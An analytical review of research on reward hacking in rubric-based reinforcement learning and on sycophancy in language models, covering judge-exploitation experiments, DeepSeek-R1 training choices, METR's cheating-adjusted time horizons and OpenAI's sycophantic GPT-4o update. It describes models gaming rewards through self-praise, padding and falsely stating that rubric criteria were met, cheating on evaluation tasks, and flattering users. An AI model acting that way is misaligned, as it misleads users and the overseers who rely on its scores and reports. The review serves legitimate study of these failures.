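Completeness rose, while every other measured quality fell. This is unsurprising, since 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6 percent depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoids" criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers nearly tripled in length. The share met rose most for criteria requiring safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, yet the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly less safe than before.

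The rubric-free verdict has its own bias, against long answers. Its instructions tie the factual rating to the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and an answer with 30 has three, so tripling the length lowers the rating by two points even though accuracy per claim is unchanged. The data are consistent with this. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "contains" criteria tended to have more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). Judges are also told to rank a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it means much of the measured decline could come from writing too much. If the model regained the lost points when told to be brief, training would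 have changed its style more than its ability.

HealthBench cannot show which verdict is right, because it also grades answers with rubrics and can therefore miss the same flaws as the training reward. Physicians wrote its criteria independently of the training rubrics, but 76.1 percent of the weight again goes to criteria that reward including something, so a longer answer has more chances to score. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, the strong-judge model's benchmark score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while its rubric-free overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

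Both kinds of measurement rank the model trained with the strong judge above the one trained with the weak judge. Without a rubric, the medical model's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the ratings fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Because one measure favors long answers and the other penalizes them, their agreement is fairly secure evidence, within these runs, that a better judge yields a better model.

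The matching intervention for rubric incompleteness would be to train on a fuller rubric with everything else fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues list reweighted criteria and added penalties as future work, and describe their account of the rubric's role as correlational. *RubricArmor* addresses incompleteness by repairing rubrics before training starts.

### Adding a known flaw

CHERRL, from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the confusion between a noisy judge and an exploitable one, because each biased run adds a single known flaw to the same judge:

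training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge and lies between 0 and 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if not. The four features are certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular output format, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with each feature on both instruction following and healthcare, for a total of eight settings.

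In all six settings where the model learned to exploit the bonus, it scored lower than the cleanly trained model on the benchmark for its task. In four of them it also scored lower than the starting model. On instruction following, for instance, the model scored 27.3 after training with either the bonus for favoured words or the bonus for format, compared with 33.3 after clean training. The ordinary judge was the same throughout, so added noise cannot easily explain these losses. Exploiting a learned reward can hold back a skill, at least when the flaw is worth half the full range of the clean score.

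The researchers then asked why the model found some flaws early and others late. They compared how common each feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, using an odds ratio:

OR = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers)

If 20 percent of successful answers and 10 percent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

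| Setting | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Healthcare, blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Healthcare, favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Healthcare, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The proposed explanation is that ordinary training reinforces whatever appears in good answers, so a feature that accompanies success becomes more common even before its bonus has much effect. The bonus then drives further increases. The experiments cover only six settings, and the pattern depends somewhat on the measurement window. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio is 1.01 for format and 0.78 for favoured words in healthcare, although the model found the favoured-words flaw far sooner.

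The researchers treat how fast a hack spreads after the model finds it as a separate property, which they call exploitability. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained Qwen3-4B produced the favoured words every time, the blessing in 98.7 percent of attempts and self-praise in 95 percent, but the format in only 66 percent. The format was also the only hack that spread slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking happen earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133 for favoured words in healthcare. But it did not change how fast the format hack spread, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers regardless of the bonus.

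These results suggest that the size of a flaw in an ordinary judge matters less than one might expect in determining whether it limits training. A strong bias toward something the model hardly ever writes could do no harm, as happened in the two settings without hacking. A mild preference for length is more dangerous, because longer answers are often better and any model can write more. The answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, which tripled in length, fit that description, although nobody measured an odds ratio there.

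### Whether a verifier could do the same job

Programmatic verifiers are the obvious candidate for the no-substitute test, and *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with a learned reward model. Every run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not yet tuned to follow instructions, on 5,000 prompts for 60 updates. The runs differed in their prompts and rewards. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with a reference answer, or open-ended chat. The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. For the multi-subject questions, a small language model did the checking, so that reward is not strictly programmatic, but the model only compared the final answer with the reference.

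The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Multi-subject | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
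| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Multi-subject | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The choice of training reward hardly affected performance in mathematics but mattered a great deal in conversation, and the reward model helped more as the prompts became more open-ended. Yin and colleagues conclude that training with answer checking plateaus far below training with the reward model. Their mathematics run supports this, since it gained almost nothing on AlpacaEval 2 in the last third of training. The multi-subject run was still improving, from 31.2 to 35.1 over the same stretch. However, General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same kind of check on 46 times as many prompts, reached only 30.3, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.

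The study could not include training on chat prompts with an answer check, because chat prompts have no reference answers. It shows that checkable questions are a poor substitute for open-ended ones, but not what a verifier would achieve if someone found a way to write one for chat. The capability claim therefore passes the no-substitute test here, though only against the verifiers tried.

The same study also contains evidence against the claim at this scale. Training used no KL penalty, which should make overoptimization easier, but the score on open-ended requests rose throughout the chat run, from 42.4 after 5 passes through the prompts to 45.1 after 10 and 61.2 after 15. The final score also rose with the number of chat prompts, from 34.8 with 1,000 to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. The larger sets also received more updates, so these runs don't separate the effect of data from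 that of compute. The claim fails the divergence test because the score was still rising when training ended. Longer training might have led to exploitation, but in these runs the developer would have run out of budget first.

The size of these gains depends on which model judges the responses. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When they repeated the comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat model scored 21.9, compared with 8.9 and 11.4 for the two answer-checked models. The ranking stayed the same, but the chat model's lead shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13. Both judges are language models, and they may share biases with the reward model that people do not have. The chat model stayed well ahead on Arena-Hard when scores were controlled for length and formatting, so the simplest shared biases, toward longer or more formatted responses, do not explain its lead.

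### What carries over to frontier training

All these models have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and the evidence on scale is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again began near 39 percent and climbed by about 25 points, so the effect does not disappear within that range. But the larger models also earned higher scores from the panel, and by the paper's figures the largest one's panel score was highest at step 400, its last checkpoint, so it had not begun to fall when training stopped. In the untreated medical runs of *Rubric Dropout*, the gap between training judge and gold judge narrowed from 50.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 40.3 at 8 billion. CHERRL suggests that larger scale may also increase exploitation, because a more capable model can produce patterns that are too difficult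 for a small one. These results do not support confident extrapolation to models far outside this size range.

How capable the judge is relative to the model may matter more than size. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a 120-billion-parameter judge is graded by a far more capable model. A laboratory training its most capable model has no such grader, apart from people and the model's own earlier versions. The weak-judge runs may therefore resemble frontier training more closely than the strong-judge runs do, even though any frontier judge would be far better than GPT-4o-mini. However, these experiments kept the reward fixed, whereas a laboratory can inspect the answers partway through training, rewrite the rubric or retrain the reward model, and continue. The peaks in these runs are limits for one fixed reward, and may be a poor guide to training in which the developer keeps repairing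 it.

Chance may also explain some of the weak-judge run's decline on HealthBench, which was 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. When Yin and colleagues trained one of their configurations twice, the two runs differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks. The HealthBench decline is probably real, since it was fairly steady across checkpoints and the panel's score also slipped, but its exact size deserves little weight.

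AI judges are adequate for showing that two scores diverge, or that a model writes more self-praise when a bonus rewards it. In CHERRL, two authors also scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI judges are much less reliable on whether a model has improved overall, since the same three frontier models reversed their verdict on the medical model when the researchers removed the rubric. None of the three studies had people compare a trained model's answers with those of the model it was trained from. A blind comparison of the two medical models by physicians and patients could show whether the extra completeness is worth the extra errors and length.

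## Whether the capability limit binds at leading laboratories

Leading laboratories seldom publish pairs of training runs that differ only in the reward. But they sometimes report how long they were willing to optimize a learned reward, which is indirect evidence of when they expected that reward to fail.

The clearest case is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its open reasoning model. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required more compute and complicated the process. It used programmatic verifiers instead. A sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on rewards from fixed rules alone, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

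DeepSeek-R1 needed a learned reward for general requests. Its helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, gives the same step counts and the same reason for using preference rewards so briefly, that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 26 times as many steps as R1 trained on preference rewards.

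The table shows the model's scores as training went on, with the two open-ended benchmarks on the right.

| Stage completed | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

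The final stage brought by far the largest gains on open-ended requests, so a short period of training on learned reward probably helped a great deal. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may be an artefact, because DeepSeek used that benchmark's prompt format to label the reward model's training pairs. It is also unclear from the scores whether the model was still improving at step 400.

DeepSeek's evidence of reward hacking is a training curve on which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, falls. But the reward was never meant to measure programming skill, so the answers may still have been getting more helpful. Training on general requests might also have eroded coding skill without the model exploiting the reward. The curve gives a good reason to stop the run, but it is weak evidence that open-ended skill had peaked.

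Guo and colleagues nevertheless treat the limit as real. They write that scaling up reinforcement learning "remains an open challenge" for tasks without a reliable reward model. For such tasks, they report using human annotation to create training examples and running only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model from StepFun, another Chinese company, reports an experiment closer to the better-reward test. For tasks without a verifier, StepFun's reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and lowers the reward if the response is too long. In a test of 200 training steps on an internal model, adding a component called MetaRM to this reward model raised every benchmark score by between 0.5 and 3 percent. The better reward helped, but not by much. However, 200 steps may be too few to show the full difference,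 since the models trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges were equally good at step 50 but clearly differed later.

StepFun also departed from DeepSeek's policy of avoiding learned rewards for reasoning. Over 450 steps, verifiers based on a language model outperformed a rule-based checker by an average of 2.0 percent on science and mathematics tasks. Relying on rules can also limit training, because a rule may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form.

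### How far remedies move the peak

Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge raised the peak, increasing the best gain on HealthBench by about a third. Cheaper remedies have had mixed results.

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized" then earns credit for it only on the steps that include that criterion. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. These are the gold scores with and without dropout of about half the criteria:

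| Domain | Peak, full rubric | Peak, dropout | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. Across five dropout rates in medicine, the best checkpoints scored between 30.6 and 31.5, compared with 31.2 without dropout. A developer who releases the best saved checkpoint would gain almost nothing from dropout in medicine. In science, the peak rose by 2.3 points, but with one run per condition that could be chance.

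The unchanged peak is only weak evidence against the capability claim, because dropout left most of the exploitation in place. Sampling the criteria doesn't make a lenient judge stricter about the ones that remain. In medicine, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected fell only from 40.4 to 37.2 percent.

*EvoRS*, from September 2026, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, an AI agent examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a fault and proposes several repairs. A repair may change the criteria, how the system scores them or how it combines the scores. The system then rescores the same stored responses under each proposal, and adopts one only if it corrects the fault without distorting sound scores. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged the verdicts of three outside judges.

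| Reward during training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubrics for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Whole reward changes | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final version of that reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

In roleplay, the fixed rubrics left the model slightly worse than it began, while the changing reward improved it by 4.8 points. When the researchers used the final *EvoRS* reward unchanged throughout training (last row), it did no better than an ordinary rubric, so the benefit came from repairing the reward as the model changed. This supports the suspicion that peaks measured under a fixed reward understate what a laboratory can reach. In writing, however, the full method gained only half a point over fixed rubrics. The scores are also for final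 models, so some of the roleplay gap may come from a late decline under the fixed rewards that early stopping would have avoided.

Repairs during training can also do harm. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider an answer that must have both the right format and the right content, with a separate verifier for format. Suppose the developer checks this verifier by measuring how often it scores a fully successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. If q is the share of failed answers whose format is nonetheless right, a perfect format verifier gets

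1 − q/2.

On a set of school mathematics problems, training raised q from 0.16 to 0.96 as the model mastered the format. The measure for a perfect verifier therefore fell from 0.92 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, although the verifier had not changed. A developer who thought the verifier had deteriorated might retrain it on the model's latest answers, which contain hardly any format errors to learn from. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, such retraining made a verifier worse at its task and led to more violations of the constraint it was meant to enforce. Developers can avoid this problem by testing each verifier on the failures it is meant to catch and keeping examples of those failures in its training data. Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any laboratory follows exactly this procedure.

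### A ceiling or a price

A reward can limit a training run because no better reward exists, or because the developer chose not to pay for one. Only the first reason sets a ceiling on capability. *Rubric Dropout* justifies its weak training judge by cost, since the gold judge is about 20 times as expensive, but the difference is small in absolute terms. Suppose a run has 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, and grading each answer takes 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At the prices in the paper, the weak judge would cost about $300 and the gold judge about $6,500. By comparison, DeepSeek estimated the compute cost of R1 and R1-Zero together at $294,000. The extra cost of the gold judge matters to a university group running dozens of experiments, but it would not stop a leading laboratory.

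A leading laboratory may have no stronger model to use as a judge. It can still pay for experts, for several independent gradings of each answer, or for a judge with search tools and more time. These help as long as checking an answer is easier than writing it. For example, a model that could not have written a good legal brief may still be able to confirm that every case cited in the brief exists. Where even experts with ample time cannot tell which of two answers is better, such as two long-term business strategies, spending more on judges helps little, and the capability limit is close to absolute.

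In an intermediate case, improvement remains possible but requires steeply increasing amounts of data. If the best achievable gold reward grows in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues found, a 10 percent improvement takes 3.8 times as much data for a developer with 600 comparisons and 14 times as much for one with 300,000. The second figure extrapolates beyond their data. A laboratory could always buy more data, but at some point the improvement would not justify the expense. Exploitation would then limit the model in practice, even without a fixed ceiling.

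### Rising scores and what they measure

The main argument against a binding limit is that models kept improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, roughly its pace since 2024. If exploitation were holding laboratories back, one might expect some sign of it by now.

However, most of the benchmarks behind such measures check a final answer or run a program. Laboratories can train for these tasks with programmatic verifiers, so the scores could keep rising even if learned rewards no longer helped. Performance on these tasks can also improve much more than performance on open-ended ones. DeepSeek's first stage of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 15 points, but on two benchmarks that grade open-ended answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 5.7 and the Arena-Hard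 score fell by 3.8.

Steady progress is also compatible with a binding constraint. The bakery described earlier could add an oven every year and still be short of oven space. Laboratories have been improving their rewards along with everything else, so how much rewards limit capability depends on how much faster open-ended skills would have improved with even better ones. Rising scores do rule out the strongest version of the capability claim, that exploitation halts progress in general.

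Exploitation can also raise measured capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not regard these figures as robust, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Still, a single scoring decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20. The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating.

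This finding concerns behaviour during evaluation, so it cannot show whether exploitation limited the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. It does weaken the argument from rising scores, since part of a rise can come from models cheating more effectively. Rising scores are useful evidence here only if someone has checked how the models achieved them.

### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Suppose that open-ended skills really are improving more slowly than mathematics and programming. Exploitation is one possible reason among several.

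The reward may run out of information. Many laboratories use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek also used. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and response i gets an advantage A_i that determines how strongly training reinforces it:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

With rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the best response has an advantage of about 1.4 and the worst about −1.4. If all four receive 1.0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In a rubric-trained run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses received full credit for 41.2 percent of prompts by step 600. Exploitation may explain some of this, because the model increasingly wrote that it had met the rubric when the required derivation or explanation was missing. But the signal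 would also disappear if the model had really mastered an easy rubric.

The optimization may also become unstable. *Autorubric* reports a small run, on 321 prompts, in which the score on separate validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The training reward also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the prompts to 0.698 in the fifth. This points away from overoptimization, because a model that is successfully exploiting its reward should score higher on it. Response length did not climb steadily either, as it might if the reward favored long answers, but *Autorubric* does not rule out other faults in the reward.

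A shortage of suitable tasks may also limit capability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reliable reward has limited value if the model keeps encountering familiar or uninformative situations. Returns to reinforcement learning may also diminish as compute grows, whatever reward is used.

A laboratory could separate most of these explanations with four runs from the same checkpoint, using equal compute:

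- Run A keeps the current judge and tasks.
- Run B uses a better judge.
- Run C uses the better judge but adds random marking errors, until it gives false credit and withholds deserved credit as often as the current judge does.
- Run D keeps the current judge but uses new and more varied tasks.

Experts would then compare the answers without knowing which run produced each one. Run C separates the effect of noise from that of exploitation, because a model cannot learn to exploit random errors.

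| Main limit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Exploitation of the judge | B and C both beat A |
| Noise in the judge's marks | B beats A, but C does not |
| Shortage of useful tasks | D beats A, but B does not |
| Optimization method or the model itself | No run clearly beats A |

A reward that no longer distinguishes between responses could make both B and D look better, so the laboratory would also need to record how often all the responses to a prompt receive the same score. It would have to continue the runs well past the point at which it normally stops and have the experts grade several checkpoints from each run. Otherwise, it could not tell a higher peak from a slower decline.

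## Sycophancy in released models

AI assistants agreed with users too readily long before the current generation of models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five leading assistants on four kinds of free-form task and found sycophancy in all of them. They also analysed a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching the user's views was among the best predictors in that analysis of which answer people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. Later researchers concluded from this that raters like agreement, the reward model learns this preference and training amplifies it, which became the standard explanation.

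### How common it is now

Current models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) reports results from multi-turn conversations with eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), the sycophancy failure rate ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight failed about half the time or more.

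A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first cut the sycophancy rate to 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The models were evidently able to disagree but often did not by default. The same instruction also made them colder. On separate conversations that test for this opposite failure, the rate rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 percent for Gemini.

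Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. By this measure, 14 models from several developers had rates between 0.18 and 47.88 percent. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate in all 14, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The profile didn't change the reward used to train each model, so training alone doesn't determine how sycophantic a model is in use.

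*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots models by release date and shows no clear trend in sycophancy. All the models gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. This imbalance has grown slightly since 2024, but the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Laboratories have expanded reinforcement learning over that period and have also worked to reduce sycophancy, so the flat trend is weak evidence about the effect of either.

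### From comparisons to a biased reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) state the standard explanation mathematically. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for InstructGPT. The paper considers prompts that reveal a false belief, such as when a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. The starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user, and raters compare the answers.

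Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can tilt the reward toward agreement. For each such pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The bias in the data is

B = average of ln [P / (1 − P)].

Let Δ be the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then Δ equals B. For example, if raters prefer agreement in 60 percent of pairs, Δ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, Δ is still positive as long as B is large enough relative to the error.

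B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the rest are so poor that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons, but B is −0.09 because the few large losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how far real preference data favor agreeable answers by having a language model rate how agreeable each answer was in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, crowdworkers choose between answers as if they were the user. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and Community Alignment samples annotators in five countries. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out pairs with equally agreeable answers.

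| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | "More" as a share of unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right. But a 59 percent preference is close to the 60 percent in the example above, and optimization can amplify a preference of that size considerably. The datasets also disagree on the cases that matter most, which are invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one far more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena (a margin of 23.4 points), slightly more often in HH-RLHF (3.4 points) and slightly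 less often in Community Alignment (−2.3 points).

Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that data collected this way produce more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this. The large margin in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture, though the three datasets differ in many other ways.

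### From a biased reward to a sycophantic model

The second half of the analysis takes the reward as given. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the starting model:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) e^{βr(y)} / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and β is the optimization pressure, which grows as the KL penalty weakens. PPO only approximates this ideal. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not, so that the average of g is the rate of agreement:

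rate = Σ g π₀ e^{βr} / Σ π₀ e^{βr}

Differentiating this fraction with respect to β gives

d(rate)/dβ = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r) = Cov(g, r),

where the averages are over answers from the current policy π_β. At each moment, then, agreement becomes more common if it goes with higher reward among the answers the model is now writing, and less common if it goes with lower reward. The same identity holds for any other behaviour, such as padding or refusing.

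When a share p of the answers agree, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the current reward gap. Suppose every agreeing answer scores exactly Δ more than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^{βΔ}. If the starting model agrees 40 percent of the time and βΔ = 1, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, so the trained model agrees 64 percent of the time. Raters with a 60 percent preference for agreement would produce this result at a β of about 2.5.

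| Starting rate | Rate at βΔ = 1 | Rate at βΔ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% |
| 92% | 96.9% | 98.8% |

The same bias changes a model's behavior most when the model is undecided. Training has little to amplify in a model that knows the answer and almost never endorses the mistake, and a model that already agrees nearly every time cannot get much worse.

In practice, rewards vary within each group, and under strong optimization the highest scores dominate. Suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an exceptionally good one, scores 5. Agreement has the higher average score, so weak optimization (β = 0.1) raises the rate of agreement slightly, from 40 to 41 percent. At β = 1, the exceptional corrections outweigh the other answers, and agreement falls to 10 percent. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very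 high scores could make a model more sycophantic under strong optimization, even if the reward favours honesty on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. They took questions from the dataset of Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored them. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, so the reward models scored accuracy higher in most cases. Part of the difference in scores may be due to the encouraging tone that the first instruction produces.

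The next experiment used best-of-n selection with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so the experiment mainly confirms that a gap measured on scripted answers carries over to answers the language model generates itself. That language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

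The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = max {0, (1/β) ln (m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{βr} over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the illustration λ equals Δ, which cancels the gap and brings the rate back from 64 to 40 percent. They proved that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. They did not test the correction, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. In practice someone has to build a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and a model can learn to exploit a detector too. The penalty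 also leaves the original 40 percent in place.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

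The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

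Before the release, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed test sets. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines discourage the behaviour, but it did not test for sycophancy before launch. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

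The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the tests' measures. If users like flattery, it will score well on both the reward and the tests. These ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy.

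OpenAI responded late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT‑4o, a process that took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy evaluations in the launch process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

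OpenAI's account gives good but incomplete evidence on the safety claim's growth test. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic than the old one, but OpenAI published no rates of sycophancy, and the update changed more than the reward. The account only partly meets the scoring test, because OpenAI reports that user feedback can favour agreement but gives no rewards for matched flattering and honest answers. And if the primary reward signal did hold sycophancy in check, at least one of the rewards in use opposed the behaviour.

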